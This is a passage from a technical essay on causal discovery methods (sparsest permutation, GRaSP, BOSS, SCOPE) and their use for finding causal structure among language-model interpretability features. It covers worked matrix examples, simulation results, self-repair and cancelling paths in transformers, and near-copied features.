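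PC finds all three independences and deletes three lines, including the true one between IQ and school. It ends with IQ → prize ← skills — school. This graph violates the Markov condition because it implies that IQ and school are uncorrelated over all people, but their correlation is 0.45.

SP can use the accidental independence only under an ordering that tests IQ and school given the prize alone, which requires skills to come last. This removes the arrow between IQ and school but adds two others. One is between IQ and skills, because their test now conditions on the prize as well as school. The other is between school and prize, because skills are no longer in the conditioning set. The resulting graph has five arrows, one more than the true graph. Of the 24 orderings, 4 give four arrows, 12 give five and 8 give six.

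The four winning orderings have the prize last and don't have school third. They produce three equivalent graphs, which combine into a partly directed one:

- IQ → prize ← skills, with both directions settled
- IQ — school — skills, with neither direction settled

SP therefore keeps the connection between IQ and school, though it can't tell which influences which.

The example also shows why one has to count arrows. Under the ordering IQ, prize, school, skills, the five-arrow graph satisfies the Markov condition, and removing any arrow would break it. The five-arrow graph also implies the accidental independence, which the true graph doesn't. Raskutti and Uhler show that both graphs would remain under a rule that rejects a graph only if another valid graph implies all the same independences and more.

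Lam, Andrews and Ramsey (2022), in *Greedy Relaxations of the Sparsest Permutation Algorithm*, assembled more cases in which SMR holds but distributional faithfulness fails: 10 Gaussian and 84 discrete models over four variables, and 61 graphs over five variables in which cancelling influences make a pair independent. They chose these cases to test search algorithms, so the counts don't measure how often such cases would occur in data.

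### The same search as a matrix problem

For Gaussian variables, one can read off the arrows by factoring a matrix. The precision matrix is the inverse of the covariance matrix. A zero in it means that two variables are uncorrelated once one controls linearly for all the others. The date collider has this precision matrix:

| | M | N | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| **N** | 1 | 2 | −1 |
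| **D** | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The precision matrix contains no zeros, although M and N have no arrow between them. Oh and colleagues split each entry into two parts. A direct arrow contributes minus its weight, divided by the error variance of the variable it points to. Each shared child contributes the product of its two incoming weights, divided by its own error variance. M and N have a direct part of 0, and their shared child D contributes 1 × 1 = 1. Their entry is therefore 1, so reading arrows directly from the matrix would wrongly connect them.

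The Cholesky factor removes the mistake if the variables are in the right order. It is a lower-triangular matrix L, with zeros above the diagonal, such that the precision matrix equals L times its transpose. Software usually computes it one column at a time, so the calculation has to start with the variable that comes last causally. Here that means listing the variables as D, N, M:

| | D | N | M |
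|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **N** | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| **M** | −1 | 1 | 2 |

1. The first column of L is the first column of this matrix divided by the square root of its top entry, which gives 1, −1, −1. The two nonzero entries below the diagonal are the arrows N → D and M → D. Reversing their signs gives the weights, both 1.
2. Subtract from each entry in the remaining block the product of the two matching entries in that column. The entry for N and M becomes 1 − (−1)(−1) = 0, and the two diagonal entries become 2 − 1 = 1.
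3. What remains is the precision matrix of N and M alone, without D. Its zero shows that N and M need no arrow.

The finished factor has two nonzero entries below the diagonal, one per arrow:

| | D | N | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **N** | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **M** | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The order is reversed because the precision matrix conditions on all other variables, and only the last variable in a causal ordering has all the others as predecessors. Once the calculation removes that variable, the next-to-last one is in the same position. Factoring the matrix in the order M, N, D instead gives a lower factor with three nonzero entries, because it describes the graph for the ordering D, N, M. Raskutti and Uhler avoid the reversal by keeping the causal order and using an upper-triangular factor, while Oh and colleagues use the lower factor with a reversed ordering. Code that combines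 the two conventions is worth checking on the collider first.

In either convention, SP amounts to finding the ordering whose factor has the fewest nonzero entries. For data that aren't Gaussian, a zero in the factor shows only that two variables have no linear relation given their predecessors. They may still depend on each other nonlinearly.

Numerical analysts already had fast methods for keeping Cholesky factors sparse, and Raskutti and Uhler hoped these would make SP practical for large graphs. Oh and colleagues point out that these methods are designed to minimise fill-in, which is a different goal from SP's. Fill-in is the number of entries that are zero in the original matrix but nonzero in the factor. The collider's precision matrix has no zeros, so fill-in is zero for all six orderings and cannot distinguish between them, even though two orderings give factors with two nonzero off-diagonal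 entries and the other four give factors with three.

### Arrows as a penalty on fit

With estimated covariances, hardly any entry of the factor is exactly zero. One solution is to charge for each arrow and let a better fit pay for it. Raskutti and Uhler connect SP with a method of this kind by Sara van de Geer and Peter Bühlmann, which minimises

trace(KS) − log det K + C² × (number of arrows)

where S is the sample covariance matrix, K is the precision matrix that the fitted graph implies, and C² is the price of an arrow. The first two terms measure how badly the model fits, and are lower for models under which the data are more likely. With the collider's exact covariances in place of S, the totals are:

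| Graph | Misfit | Misfit plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| M → D only | 3.69 | 3.69 + C² |
| M → D ← N | 3 | 3 + 2C² |
| Any graph with three arrows | 3 | 3 + 3C² |

The true graph wins for any price between 0 and 0.55. Above that, the graph with no arrows wins. If the covariances are exact and the price is positive but small enough, the penalised method always returns the sparsest graph that fits perfectly, which is also SP's answer. (Raskutti and Uhler state this equivalence for a price that grows without limit, but such a price would delete every arrow.)

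The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing models, sets the penalty for each edge at log(n)/n on this scale, or about 0.007 with 1,000 rows. Ng and colleagues show that in the linear Gaussian setting, an exhaustive search with BIC recovers the true class in the limit of unlimited data if and only if SMR holds, which is the same condition SP requires.

However, BIC penalizes parameters, and a parameter corresponds to an arrow only in linear models. If M, N and D were on/off variables, the collider and the chain would each have two arrows, but the collider would need 6 probabilities (one for M, one for N, and one for D under each of the four combinations of M and N) and the chain only 5. *Causal Razors* (2023) finds that for discrete variables, having the fewest arrows and having the fewest parameters are logically independent criteria. A researcher who reduces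 features to active or inactive and runs a BIC search may therefore get a different graph from SP's.

### Finite data and the original simulations

With a finite table, SP has to decide from a sample whether each partial correlation is zero. Raskutti and Uhler use a test due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. From the sample partial correlation r it computes

z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r))

and declares the pair dependent if √(n − s − 3) × |z| exceeds a cutoff, where n is the number of rows and s is the number of variables in the conditioning set. At the 1% level the cutoff is 2.58. With 1,000 rows and one conditioning variable, the test treats sample correlations below about 0.08 as zero. With the 300 rows and 64 features that Meherab and colleagues used, a test that conditions on the other 62 features would treat anything below about 0.17 as zero.

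So an algorithm can go wrong even when an independence is only approximate. In the Nobel example, any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on the arrow from IQ to school leaves a partial correlation below 0.07 in size between IQ and school given the prize. With 1,000 rows, the test would miss this dependence more often than not, and PC would delete the arrow. SP would usually keep it, for the same reason as in the exact case. To guarantee that SP works reliably with enough data, Raskutti and Uhler strengthen SMR by requiring it to hold even when every partial correlation below some threshold in size is counted as zero. This assumption is again weaker than the corresponding version of distributional faithfulness.

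The opposite mistake, in which a test misses a true independence, harms SP more than SGS, an algorithm that works like PC but tries every conditioning set. In the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, suppose the only wrong test result is that variables 1 and 4 are dependent given 2 and 3. SGS still deletes the line between 1 and 4 because it also finds them independent given 3 alone. Under the true ordering, SP runs only the faulty test for this pair, so it draws a fourth arrow. Raskutti and Uhler show that no other ordering does better, so SP fails. Treating the tokens of one sentence as independent rows would cause many mistakes of this kind.

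To see which effect matters more, Raskutti and Uhler simulated linear SEMs with Gaussian errors and 3 to 8 variables. For each setting they drew 100 random DAGs, with densities ranging from an average of 0.2 neighbours per variable to complete graphs. The weights were between 0.25 and 1 in absolute value. They generated 1,000 or 10,000 rows per graph and ran the tests at levels of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, which had worked best for PC and SGS. They compared SP with these two methods and with greedy equivalence search (GES), which adds and then removes arrows to improve a score, and max-min hill-climbing (MMHC), which uses tests to narrow down the possible connections before a similar search.

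SP connected the right pairs of variables more often than PC and SGS, which failed mainly by missing true connections. It also beat GES and MMHC, except when the true graph was complete, meaning that every pair of variables was connected. GES did better there because it tends to add too many arrows. SP's lead grew with the number of variables, even though a run counted as a failure for SP whenever the sparsest orderings disagreed about which pairs to connect.

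These results support the theory under conditions that suit SP. The equations were linear, the errors were independent, no common cause was missing and no influence was very weak. The score also left out the direction of the arrows, so it doesn't measure how often a researcher could have used SP to decide which of two variables to intervene on.

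## Searching the orderings and using the known order of layers

Ten features have 3,628,800 orderings, and 64 features have about 10^89. Reusing test results across orderings doesn't help enough, since 64 features still have about 9 × 10^21 possible tests. Lam and colleagues put the practical limit of exhaustive SP at about nine variables. Larger problems need a search that visits only a few orderings, unless the order is already known from the network.

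### Greedy SP and the tuck

Liam Solus, Yuhao Wang and Caroline Uhler developed greedy SP, which starts from any ordering, builds its graph with SP's rule, and then changes the ordering in small steps that never add an arrow. Each step reverses a covered arrow. An arrow from A to B is covered if B's parents are A, A's parents, and no others. Reversing it gives an equivalent graph, but the new ordering changes some of the tests, which may show that another arrow is unnecessary.

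For the date collider M → D ← N, a search from the ordering D, M, N could run as follows:

1. The starting graph has three arrows: D → M, D → N and M → N.
2. D → M is covered, because neither variable has another parent. Reversing it gives the ordering M, D, N, which also has three arrows.
3. D → N is now covered, because M is a parent of both. Reversing it gives M, N, D. The test for M and N no longer conditions on D, so their arrow disappears and two remain.

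The second step saves nothing, so the search has to accept ties and look several steps ahead.

Greedy SP loses SP's main advantage, not needing distributional faithfulness. Lam and colleagues proved that the standard version of greedy SP needs it, although Solus and colleagues had argued otherwise. In the Nobel example, SP's rule turns the ordering IQ, prize, school, skills into a five-arrow graph: IQ → prize → school, plus an arrow from each of these into skills. The only covered arrows lie among IQ, prize and school, and reversing them leads only to equivalent graphs with five arrows, so the search never reaches the true graph, which has four.

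GRaSP gets past this with a larger move called a tuck. To tuck an arrow from A to B, it moves B directly in front of A, along with any ancestors of B between them. In the Nobel example, tucking prize → skills moves school and skills ahead of prize. This gives the true ordering of IQ, school, skills, prize, so a single move reaches the four-arrow graph.

GRaSP has three tiers that differ in which arrows they may tuck. Lam and colleagues ran each tier on the unfaithful cases described in the previous section, using the true independences. They counted a case as solved only if the search succeeded from every starting ordering.

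| Arrows the search may tuck | Gaussian cases solved (of 10) | Discrete cases solved (of 84) | Five-variable graphs solved (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered arrows only (equivalent to greedy SP) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrows with no other directed route between their ends | 7 | 79 | 19 |
| Any arrow | 10 | 84 | 49 |

With unlimited data and search depth, all three tiers are correct under distributional faithfulness, and the third also succeeds in many cases without it. But the 12 unsolved graphs satisfy SMR, so even the third tier needs a stronger assumption than SP does. In practice, GRaSP also limits the search depth.

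On simulated linear Gaussian data with up to 100 variables, GRaSP was more accurate than PC and a fast version of GES, especially for dense graphs. Lam and colleagues also tried it on a wind-tunnel experiment with six variables, few enough to run SP as well. Both methods returned the same graph, which appeared to make the wing's angle an effect of other variables, although the experimenters had set it themselves. Since SP tries every ordering, this error probably arose because the model didn't fit the data, not because the search failed.

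### BOSS

BOSS (best order score search) takes one variable at a time, tries it in every position in the ordering and keeps the position with the best score. It cycles through the variables until no move improves the score. Andrews, Ramsey and colleagues score each ordering with BIC in *Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs Using the Best Order Score* (2023). For each variable, a grow step repeatedly adds as a parent the predecessor that most improves the score, until none improves it. A shrink step then removes parents that later additions have made redundant. BOSS stores these results and reuses them for other orderings. Mansilla and Ninad apply the same two steps to time series in *Learning Causal Structure of Time Series using Best Order Score Search* (2026).

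The proof that BOSS finds the right equivalence class assumes distributional faithfulness and an optional final phase that removes arrows from the finished graph. Andrews and colleagues left this phase out of their simulations because it didn't seem to help, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

The table compares BOSS with other methods by the share of true connections each found in random linear Gaussian graphs with 100 variables and 1,000 rows of data. At least 89% of the connections each method reported were real.

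| Method | 2 neighbours on average | 10 neighbours | 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 82% | 81% | 78% |
| GRaSP | 81% | 80% | 77% |
| Fast GES | 82% | 57% | 30% |
| PC | 76% | 51% | 27% |
| DAGMA | 65% | 41% | 16% |

Meherab and colleagues used DAGMA on their 64 features. DAGMA's results depend on a penalty and a cutoff, but at these settings it missed most connections in dense graphs.

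The search probably didn't cause BOSS's missing arrows, because the graphs it found scored better on average than the true ones. The simulated weights were spread evenly between −1 and 1, so many were too close to zero to justify the score's penalty for adding an arrow. In a simulation of brain imaging with 200 variables and weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value, BOSS found 94% of the connections.

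The largest test had 1,000 variables with 20 neighbours each. With 1,000 rows, BOSS found 80% of the connections, and 97% of the connections it reported were real. All of these simulations had linear equations and no missing common causes. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes, 2025) builds BOSS and GRaSP into methods that allow for missing common causes, which a later section covers.

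### Finding the order in the precision matrix

RFD, short for removal-fill-degree, builds an ordering from the end. Squires, Amaniampong and Uhler (2020), in *Efficient Permutation Discovery in Causal DAGs*, first connect two variables with a line wherever the precision matrix has a nonzero entry. They then ask what happens if they drop a variable k from the table. The entry for i and j changes from P_ij to

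P_ij − P_ik × P_jk / P_kk

In the date collider, dropping D changes the entry for M and N to 0, as in the Cholesky calculation, so a line disappears. In the chain M → D → N, dropping D changes the entry from 0 to 0 − (−1)(−1)/2 = −0.5, so a line appears. If the data contain exactly the independences that the graph implies, a line can disappear only if k has no descendants left in the table, so k can safely go in the last position. A new line means that k still has a descendant. RFD therefore picks the variable whose removal deletes the most lines. If no removal deletes a line, it picks the variable whose removal adds the fewest.

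Its simplest version takes a number of steps proportional to p^4, where p is the number of variables, even for dense graphs, but it is not guaranteed to find the sparsest ordering. On graphs with 20 variables, it was about as accurate as PC, GES and greedy SP. Oh and colleagues got worse results, with F1 below 0.2 and no output within their 30-minute limit for more than 200 variables.

Oh and colleagues' own method, SCOPE, handles the largest graphs. It has four steps:

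1. Estimate a sparse precision matrix.
2. For each ordering on a list of candidates, compute an approximate Cholesky factor that keeps a zero wherever the precision matrix has one.
3. Regress each variable on the parents that remain, and drop those that fail a significance test.
4. Keep the ordering with the fewest arrows.

With exact covariances, SCOPE's formulation finds the right class under SMR if the list includes a correct ordering, the approximate factorisation is exact for every candidate, and influences never cancel to produce a zero in the precision matrix. Even if the list contains no correct ordering, the graph can connect only pairs that have a direct arrow or a shared child.

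In the experiments the list had one entry, which came from a fast rule for keeping Cholesky factors sparse, so SCOPE as tested doesn't search the orderings. With 10,000 variables, 20,000 rows and up to five parents per variable, it reached an F1 of about 0.5. When Oh and colleagues supplied a correct ordering, F1 rose to about 0.9. In the same series of tests, greedy SP's F1 fell from 0.5 to 0.1 as the graphs grew, and it returned nothing beyond 800 variables.

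These F1 scores measure whether SCOPE connected the right pairs of variables, but ignore the direction of the arrows. The data were also favourable, since the equations were linear and every arrow's weight was between 0.6 and 0.8 in absolute value. A stricter measure counts how many arrows one must add, remove or redirect to correct the graph, divided by the number of true arrows, so a graph with no arrows scores 1. In another test with 10,000 variables and up to five parents each, SCOPE with its heuristic ordering scored 0.92 with 5,000 rows and 1.32 with 10,000 rows.

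Oh and colleagues also ran SCOPE on the activity of 16,325 genes in 599 breast cancer samples. Of SCOPE's direct arrows between a regulating gene and its known target, about 63% pointed the right way. PC and GES got 54%, and guessing would get 50%.

The gap between 0.5 and 0.9 suggests that finding the order is the hard part. Zantedeschi, Franceschi and colleagues (2023) warn in *DAG Learning on the Permutahedron* that when a method fixes an ordering before choosing the arrows, any mistake in the ordering carries over to the arrows.

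### Settings that change the number of arrows

Every method above has a setting that determines how strong a dependence must be to count as an arrow. For methods based on tests, this is the significance level. For methods based on BIC, it is a multiplier λ on the penalty. Adding a parent improves the score if

n × log(1 / (1 − r²)) > λ × log(n)

where n is the number of rows and r is the partial correlation between parent and child given the child's other parents. The table shows the weakest partial correlation that produces an arrow. The rows for tests assume one conditioning variable.

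| Setting | 300 rows | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at the 5% level | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Test at the 1% level | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Test at the 0.1% level | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| BIC, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| BIC, λ = 2 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| BIC, λ = 8 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

A looser setting finds more true arrows but also more false ones. Under a fixed ordering of 64 unrelated features, a test at the 1% level would produce about 20 false arrows by chance, and one at the 0.1% level about 2. With 1,000 rows, λ = 2 is about as strict as a test at the 0.02% level. In simulations with 500 variables, Andrews and colleagues raised λ from 2 to 4 and then 8, and the share of true connections that BOSS found fell from 80% to 72% and then 57%. Precision was already 98% at λ = 2, so the stricter settings gained little.

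More rows make weaker dependences detectable, which brings the graph closer to the truth if the linear model is correct. But if linear equations only approximate the network, two features may never be exactly independent given the others, and the number of arrows will keep rising with the number of rows. An arrow count is therefore hard to interpret without the setting and the sample size.

There is no standard choice. Oh and colleagues used a level of 0.01 for SCOPE's first step in their simulations but 0.99 for the gene data, because the usual value would have made the precision matrix too sparse. For network features, it seems sensible to refit the graph at several settings and on random halves of the data, and to trust mainly the arrows that keep appearing.

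### If the order is known

When the text is fixed and the features come from different layers, the network determines their order. SP then has only one ordering to consider, and it needs much weaker assumptions. A lemma by Lam and colleagues shows that the Markov condition, positivity and minimality are enough to recover the true graph. Positivity means that no combination of values is impossible, and minimality means that removing any arrow from the true graph would break the Markov condition. As in the proof for SP, a correct ordering yields only arrows that the true graph contains, and positivity ensures that the resulting graph satisfies the Markov condition. If that graph lacked a true arrow, removing the arrow from the true graph would not break the Markov condition, which contradicts minimality.

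The argument doesn't use distributional faithfulness or SMR. It also shows that the graph itself can be identified, not just its equivalence class, because the order determines the direction of every edge.

In a linear SEM, a feature's error is independent of all its predecessors, so regressing the feature on them recovers the weights in its equation. The coefficients are nonzero for parents and zero for all other predecessors. Minimality holds if every error has nonzero variance.

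Knowing the order of the layers corrects SP's error in the cancelling example from the first section, where N = D − M + e_N and SP returns the collider M → D ← N. Given the order M, D, N, regressing N on both predecessors gives a coefficient of 1 for D and −1 for M. The resulting graph has all three arrows, each in the correct direction.

Knowing the order doesn't make the errors independent. If the table omits an upstream feature that drives both M and D, the regression can still show an arrow between them.

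### One regression per feature

When the features come from distinct layers, SP reduces to one sparse regression per feature on the features in earlier layers. The lasso is a common choice for this regression. It penalises the total size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. One can then refit the equation with the remaining predictors and test each coefficient, as SCOPE does in its third step.

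With 64 features, 16 from each of four layers, regressing each feature on all the features from earlier layers takes 48 regressions. Features in the first layer have no predictors, and those in the other three layers have 16, 32 and 48 each. Features from the same layer are not used to predict each other because none of them helps to compute another. This leaves 1,536 possible arrows, each with a known direction, and no orderings to search. Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, works this way, and a later section covers its results.

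An arrow found this way is direct only relative to the chosen features. An arrow from layer 2 to layer 8 may stand for a long chain of steps through activations that aren't in the table. Adding features from the layers in between can make the arrow disappear.

### When a search is still worth running

A researcher who wants computational arrows between features at different layers, for a fixed text, should skip the search over orderings, because the order of the layers is already known and the search might get it wrong. If all the features come from one activation vector, there are no computational arrows between them to find.

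When features are merged across layers, or across the passes of a looped network, their order is unknown. Splitting the columns again by layer or pass often avoids the problem. Searching the orderings makes sense here only if the question is about the merged concepts and influence runs one way between them.

A search is most clearly useful for textual arrows, because neither layer order nor word order determines which concept influenced which. It may also be useful for averages over text that the model wrote, again if influence runs one way. Exhaustive SP is the best choice for up to about nine features because it requires only the SMR assumption. GRaSP is reasonable for up to about 100 features, and BOSS for several hundred. Both can return different graphs from different starting orderings, so each is worth running several times.

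The order is often partly known. Suppose a table contains four features of a prompt and eight features averaged over the model's answer. In a model that processes text from left to right, the answer cannot affect activations on the prompt, so the prompt features form the first tier and the answer features form the second. The search then considers only orderings that put the first tier before the second.

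This shortens the search because a feature's parents depend on which features precede it, but not on how those predecessors are ordered among themselves. One can therefore find the best order within each tier separately and add up the arrows. For the prompt and the answer, this takes 4! + 8! = 40,344 orderings instead of 12! = 479,001,600. If the prompt features come from different layers, their order is known too, and only the answer features need a search. With 64 features in eight tiers of eight, the search takes 322,560 orderings, but the tests for the last tier condition on at least 55 other features and so need many rows.

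Tiers also weaken the SMR assumption, since the true graph only has to be sparser than competing graphs that respect the tiers. How much this helps depends on which pairs the tiers order. In the cancelling example, knowing only that M comes first still allows the ordering M, N, D, which gives the false collider with two arrows. Knowing that N comes last rules out the collider. Both remaining orderings give three arrows, with M and D each pointing to N, and only the direction between M and D is undetermined.

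BOSS can enforce tiers by trying each variable only in positions within its own tier. If a tier consists of features from the same layer and the arrows are meant to represent computation, the search should also forbid arrows inside the tier. Oh and colleagues ran greedy SP with the Python package causaldag, which lets users declare in advance that certain pairs have no arrow.

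## Cancelling paths and copied features

SP can return a wrong graph when influences along different routes cancel, or when one feature is an exact or nearly exact copy of another. This can happen even if every equation is linear and every error is independent. Language models show signs of both problems. Knowing the order of the layers solves the first but not the second.

### A wrong graph that fits perfectly

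In the cancelling example from the first section, D = M + e_D and N = D − M + e_N. Substituting for D gives N = e_D + e_N. M drops out, so SMR fails and SP returns the two-arrow collider M → D ← N.

The collider also fits the data perfectly. With D = M + 0.5N + error, and an error variance of 0.5, it reproduces every variance and covariance. It goes wrong only when one uses it to predict interventions:

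| Intervention | True effect | Collider's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Raise M by 1 | N doesn't change | N doesn't change |
| Raise D by 1 | N rises by 1 | N doesn't change |
| Raise N by 1 | D doesn't change | D rises by 0.5 |
| Raise M by 1 and hold D fixed | N falls by 1 | N doesn't change |

A different set of prompts wouldn't expose the mistake, because M drops out of N however much M varies.

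Users can detect some cancellations from SP's output. If the direct arrow from IQ to prize in the Nobel example had weight −0.5, it would cancel the route through school and skills, making IQ and prize independent. SP would then find two equivalence classes with four arrows each, one of them correct, and the tie would show the user that something was wrong. Raskutti and Uhler prove that in linear Gaussian models SP always gives either the right class or a tie of this kind, provided that no accidental independence occurs within a triangle (three variables with an arrow between each pair).

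The cancelling example is a triangle, so SP returns one wrong answer with no tie. Triangles are probably common in transformers, because a feature at layer 2 can affect one at layer 8 both directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through a feature at layer 5.

### Near-cancellation

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but SP also fails if influences nearly cancel and the data has too few rows to detect the remaining dependence. The table below varies the weight of the direct arrow from M to N. The last column gives the number of data rows a test at the 5% level needs for a 50% chance of detecting that M and N are dependent.

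| Weight of M → N | Correlation of M and N | Rows for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 35 |
| −0.7 | 0.21 | 90 |
| −0.9 | 0.07 | 770 |
| −0.95 | 0.035 | 3,100 |
| −0.99 | 0.007 | 77,000 |

With the 300 rows that Meherab and colleagues had, the test would detect a weight of −0.9 about 23% of the time. In the remaining cases, SP would usually return the collider. If the order M, D, N is known, the relevant test is whether M and N are independent given D. Their partial correlation is −0.54, and about 15 rows give a 50% chance of detecting it.

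Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often random linear models come close to an accidental independence. They drew weights uniformly between −1 and 1 and found the weakest partial correlation that the graph doesn't force to be zero. With 10 variables and an average of two neighbours each, this correlation was below 0.1 in nearly every graph, below 0.01 in about 90% and below 0.001 in about 70%.

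Weak arrows cause some of these near-independences. In a tree, only one route joins any two variables, so nothing can cancel. Keeping the weights away from zero removed many of the near-independences there. This made hardly any difference in graphs where two variables each connect to all the others. Those graphs have many parallel routes, and the effects along them can cancel as easily with large weights as with small ones.

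The percentages count graphs in which at least one of the 11,520 partial correlations among ten variables was too small. They are not failure rates for SP, which fails only if small partial correlations let a wrong graph fit the data with as few arrows as the true one. Results from random weights are also weak evidence about trained networks. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that cancellation is likely in engineered and evolved systems because they contain pathways that keep them stable. For example, one gene may affect another directly while also acting through a third that compensates for the direct effect.

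### Does self-repair mean cancellation?

In language models too, later components often make up part of the loss when researchers ablate an earlier one. This is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, and that late MLPs lower the score of the token the model currently ranks highest. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes one possible mechanism, in which an early component adds x to a token's logit (the model's score for that token) and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

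The later component in this example subtracts 0.7x on ordinary inputs too, so the data that SP would use contains the cancellation. This case resembles the −0.7 row of the table above.

Other forms of repair leave no trace in ordinary data. Suppose a component P takes values between 1 and 3, a backup B equals 1 − P when P is below 1 and 0 otherwise, and the output is P + B. On ordinary inputs B is always 0, so nothing cancels. The output equals P, and the two are perfectly correlated in the table. Setting P to 0 switches B on, which repairs half the loss, so the output drops from its average of 2 to 1 instead of to 0.

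Repair therefore implies cancellation in ordinary data only if the compensating component already responds to the main one within its natural range. Studies from 2026 describe repair both with and without this response.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe dormant backups in GPT-2 small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". The margin is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Three attention heads normally produce much of this margin, but ablating them changes it by only 0.28 from 2.57 because eight backup heads compensate. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They found the backups by checking which heads become more important after the first three are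 ablated.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already active before anything is ablated. Four models judged whether statements were true. Ahmad and colleagues shifted the main signal in steps from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of 81 downstream neurons and other directions. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). A backup that switches on only after a failure would not produce this pattern. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

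The two accounts may describe the same heads. In the equation that Ahmad and colleagues use, a contribution equals a constant plus a slope times the signal, and the signal is 1 in the intact model. A head with a constant of 1 and a slope of −1 therefore contributes nothing in the intact model, so ablating it has no effect and it looks dormant. But it still responds whenever the signal changes, which is what matters for SP. We can't infer from the 52 opposing directions how common opposition is among features in general, because Ahmad and colleagues considered only directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

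Some later heads normally reduce support for the retrieved name, and they reduce it less when the retrieval weakens. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate part of this effect from the rest of the repair. On the Mary-and-John task, they ablated enough heads in each of six Pythia models to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
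|---|---|---|
| Opposition in the intact model, as a share of the margin | 25% | 5% |
| Loss offset because the opposition weakens | about 73% | about 10% |
| Loss offset by all responses together | about 110% | about 24% |

If the opposing heads respond roughly linearly, they cancel about three quarters of the retrieved signal in the small model and a tenth in the large one. In both cases, enough signal remains for a test with several hundred rows to detect the dependence, at least with noise like that in the example. The remaining repair in the small model comes mostly from other components, which may or may not respond on ordinary inputs.

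Neighbouring layers may cancel completely along some directions. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers' contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first added. GPT-2 and the Phi models didn't show the effect. Patrawala and colleagues also found a set of directions along which the next layer fully removes the previous layer's contribution.

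A feature along one of those directions reproduces the M, D, N triangle. The residual stream carries it forward with weight 1 and the next layer subtracts it with weight −1, so later features may be independent of it. I would therefore worry most about cancellation when the table includes features from adjacent layers.

### When one feature copies another

Suppose that a month feature M at layer 3 reappears at layer 5 as C = 2M, exactly, and that a date feature at layer 8 is D = C + e. The true graph is M → C → D. Under the correct ordering M, C, D, SP runs three tests:

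1. M and C are dependent, so SP draws M → C.
2. M and D are independent given C, because M affects D only through C. SP correctly draws no arrow.
3. C and D are also independent given M. Among inputs with the same M, C never varies, so it can't help to predict D. SP again draws no arrow.

D has no parent, although its correlation with C is 0.89 when M and e have variance 1. The four orderings that don't put D last give two arrows and represent this dependence, but SP rejects them because the wrong graph has only one arrow. Knowing the order of the layers doesn't help, because the true ordering, M, C, D, puts D last and gives the wrong graph.

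PC has the same problem. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes a chain of three variables in which the second is a function of the first. PC deletes the edges between the third variable and each of the other two.

The guarantees for SP don't apply here because positivity fails, meaning that some combinations of values, such as M = 1 and C = 3, never occur. The covariance matrix has no inverse, so there is no precision matrix to factor.

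Exact copies may be rare, but the residual stream produces near-copies. Each layer changes a reading along a fixed direction only by what it writes along that direction. If that addition is independent of the reading and its standard deviation is 5% of the reading's, the readings before and after the layer have a correlation of about 0.999. The layers that correct each other are an exception, because their additions oppose what is already in the stream.

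When C is a near-copy of M, SP can in principle find the arrow from C to D, but it needs more rows the closer the copy is. If C equals 2M plus a small independent error, and M and C have a correlation of 0.99, a test at the 5% level has a 50% chance of detecting the arrow with about 50 rows. The same chance requires about 480 rows at a correlation of 0.999 and about 4,800 at 0.9999. With fewer rows, D will often have no parent in SP's graph.

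By contrast, a penalised score such as BIC keeps one arrow into D, because leaving D without a parent would make the fit much worse. If M and C are exact copies, both predict D equally well and the choice between them is arbitrary. If their correlation is 0.999 and the table has 300 rows, BIC selects the wrong one about 22% of the time. GRaSP and BOSS, which usually run with BIC, should therefore keep D connected to the pair but may select the wrong member. The documentation for causal-learn's *DGES* explains a further problem with using BIC on exact copies. When M predicts C perfectly, the residual variance is zero and the score for C is no longer finite.

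### Deterministic mechanisms

A fixed text determines every activation, so one could try to reduce the errors in the equations by adding more features to the table. Lorenzo Casini and Michael Baumgartner describe a difficulty with this in their criticism of a proposal to use PC to discover which parts of a system make up its overall behaviour.

*Constitution and Causal Roles* gives the example of an amplifier with two transistors. The total gain G is the sum of the transistors' gains A and B, so any two of these numbers determine the third. Given the other two, each gain is therefore independent of everything else, including the input signal and the distortion in the loudspeaker. As a result, PC disconnects all three gains from the input, even though the input drives them.

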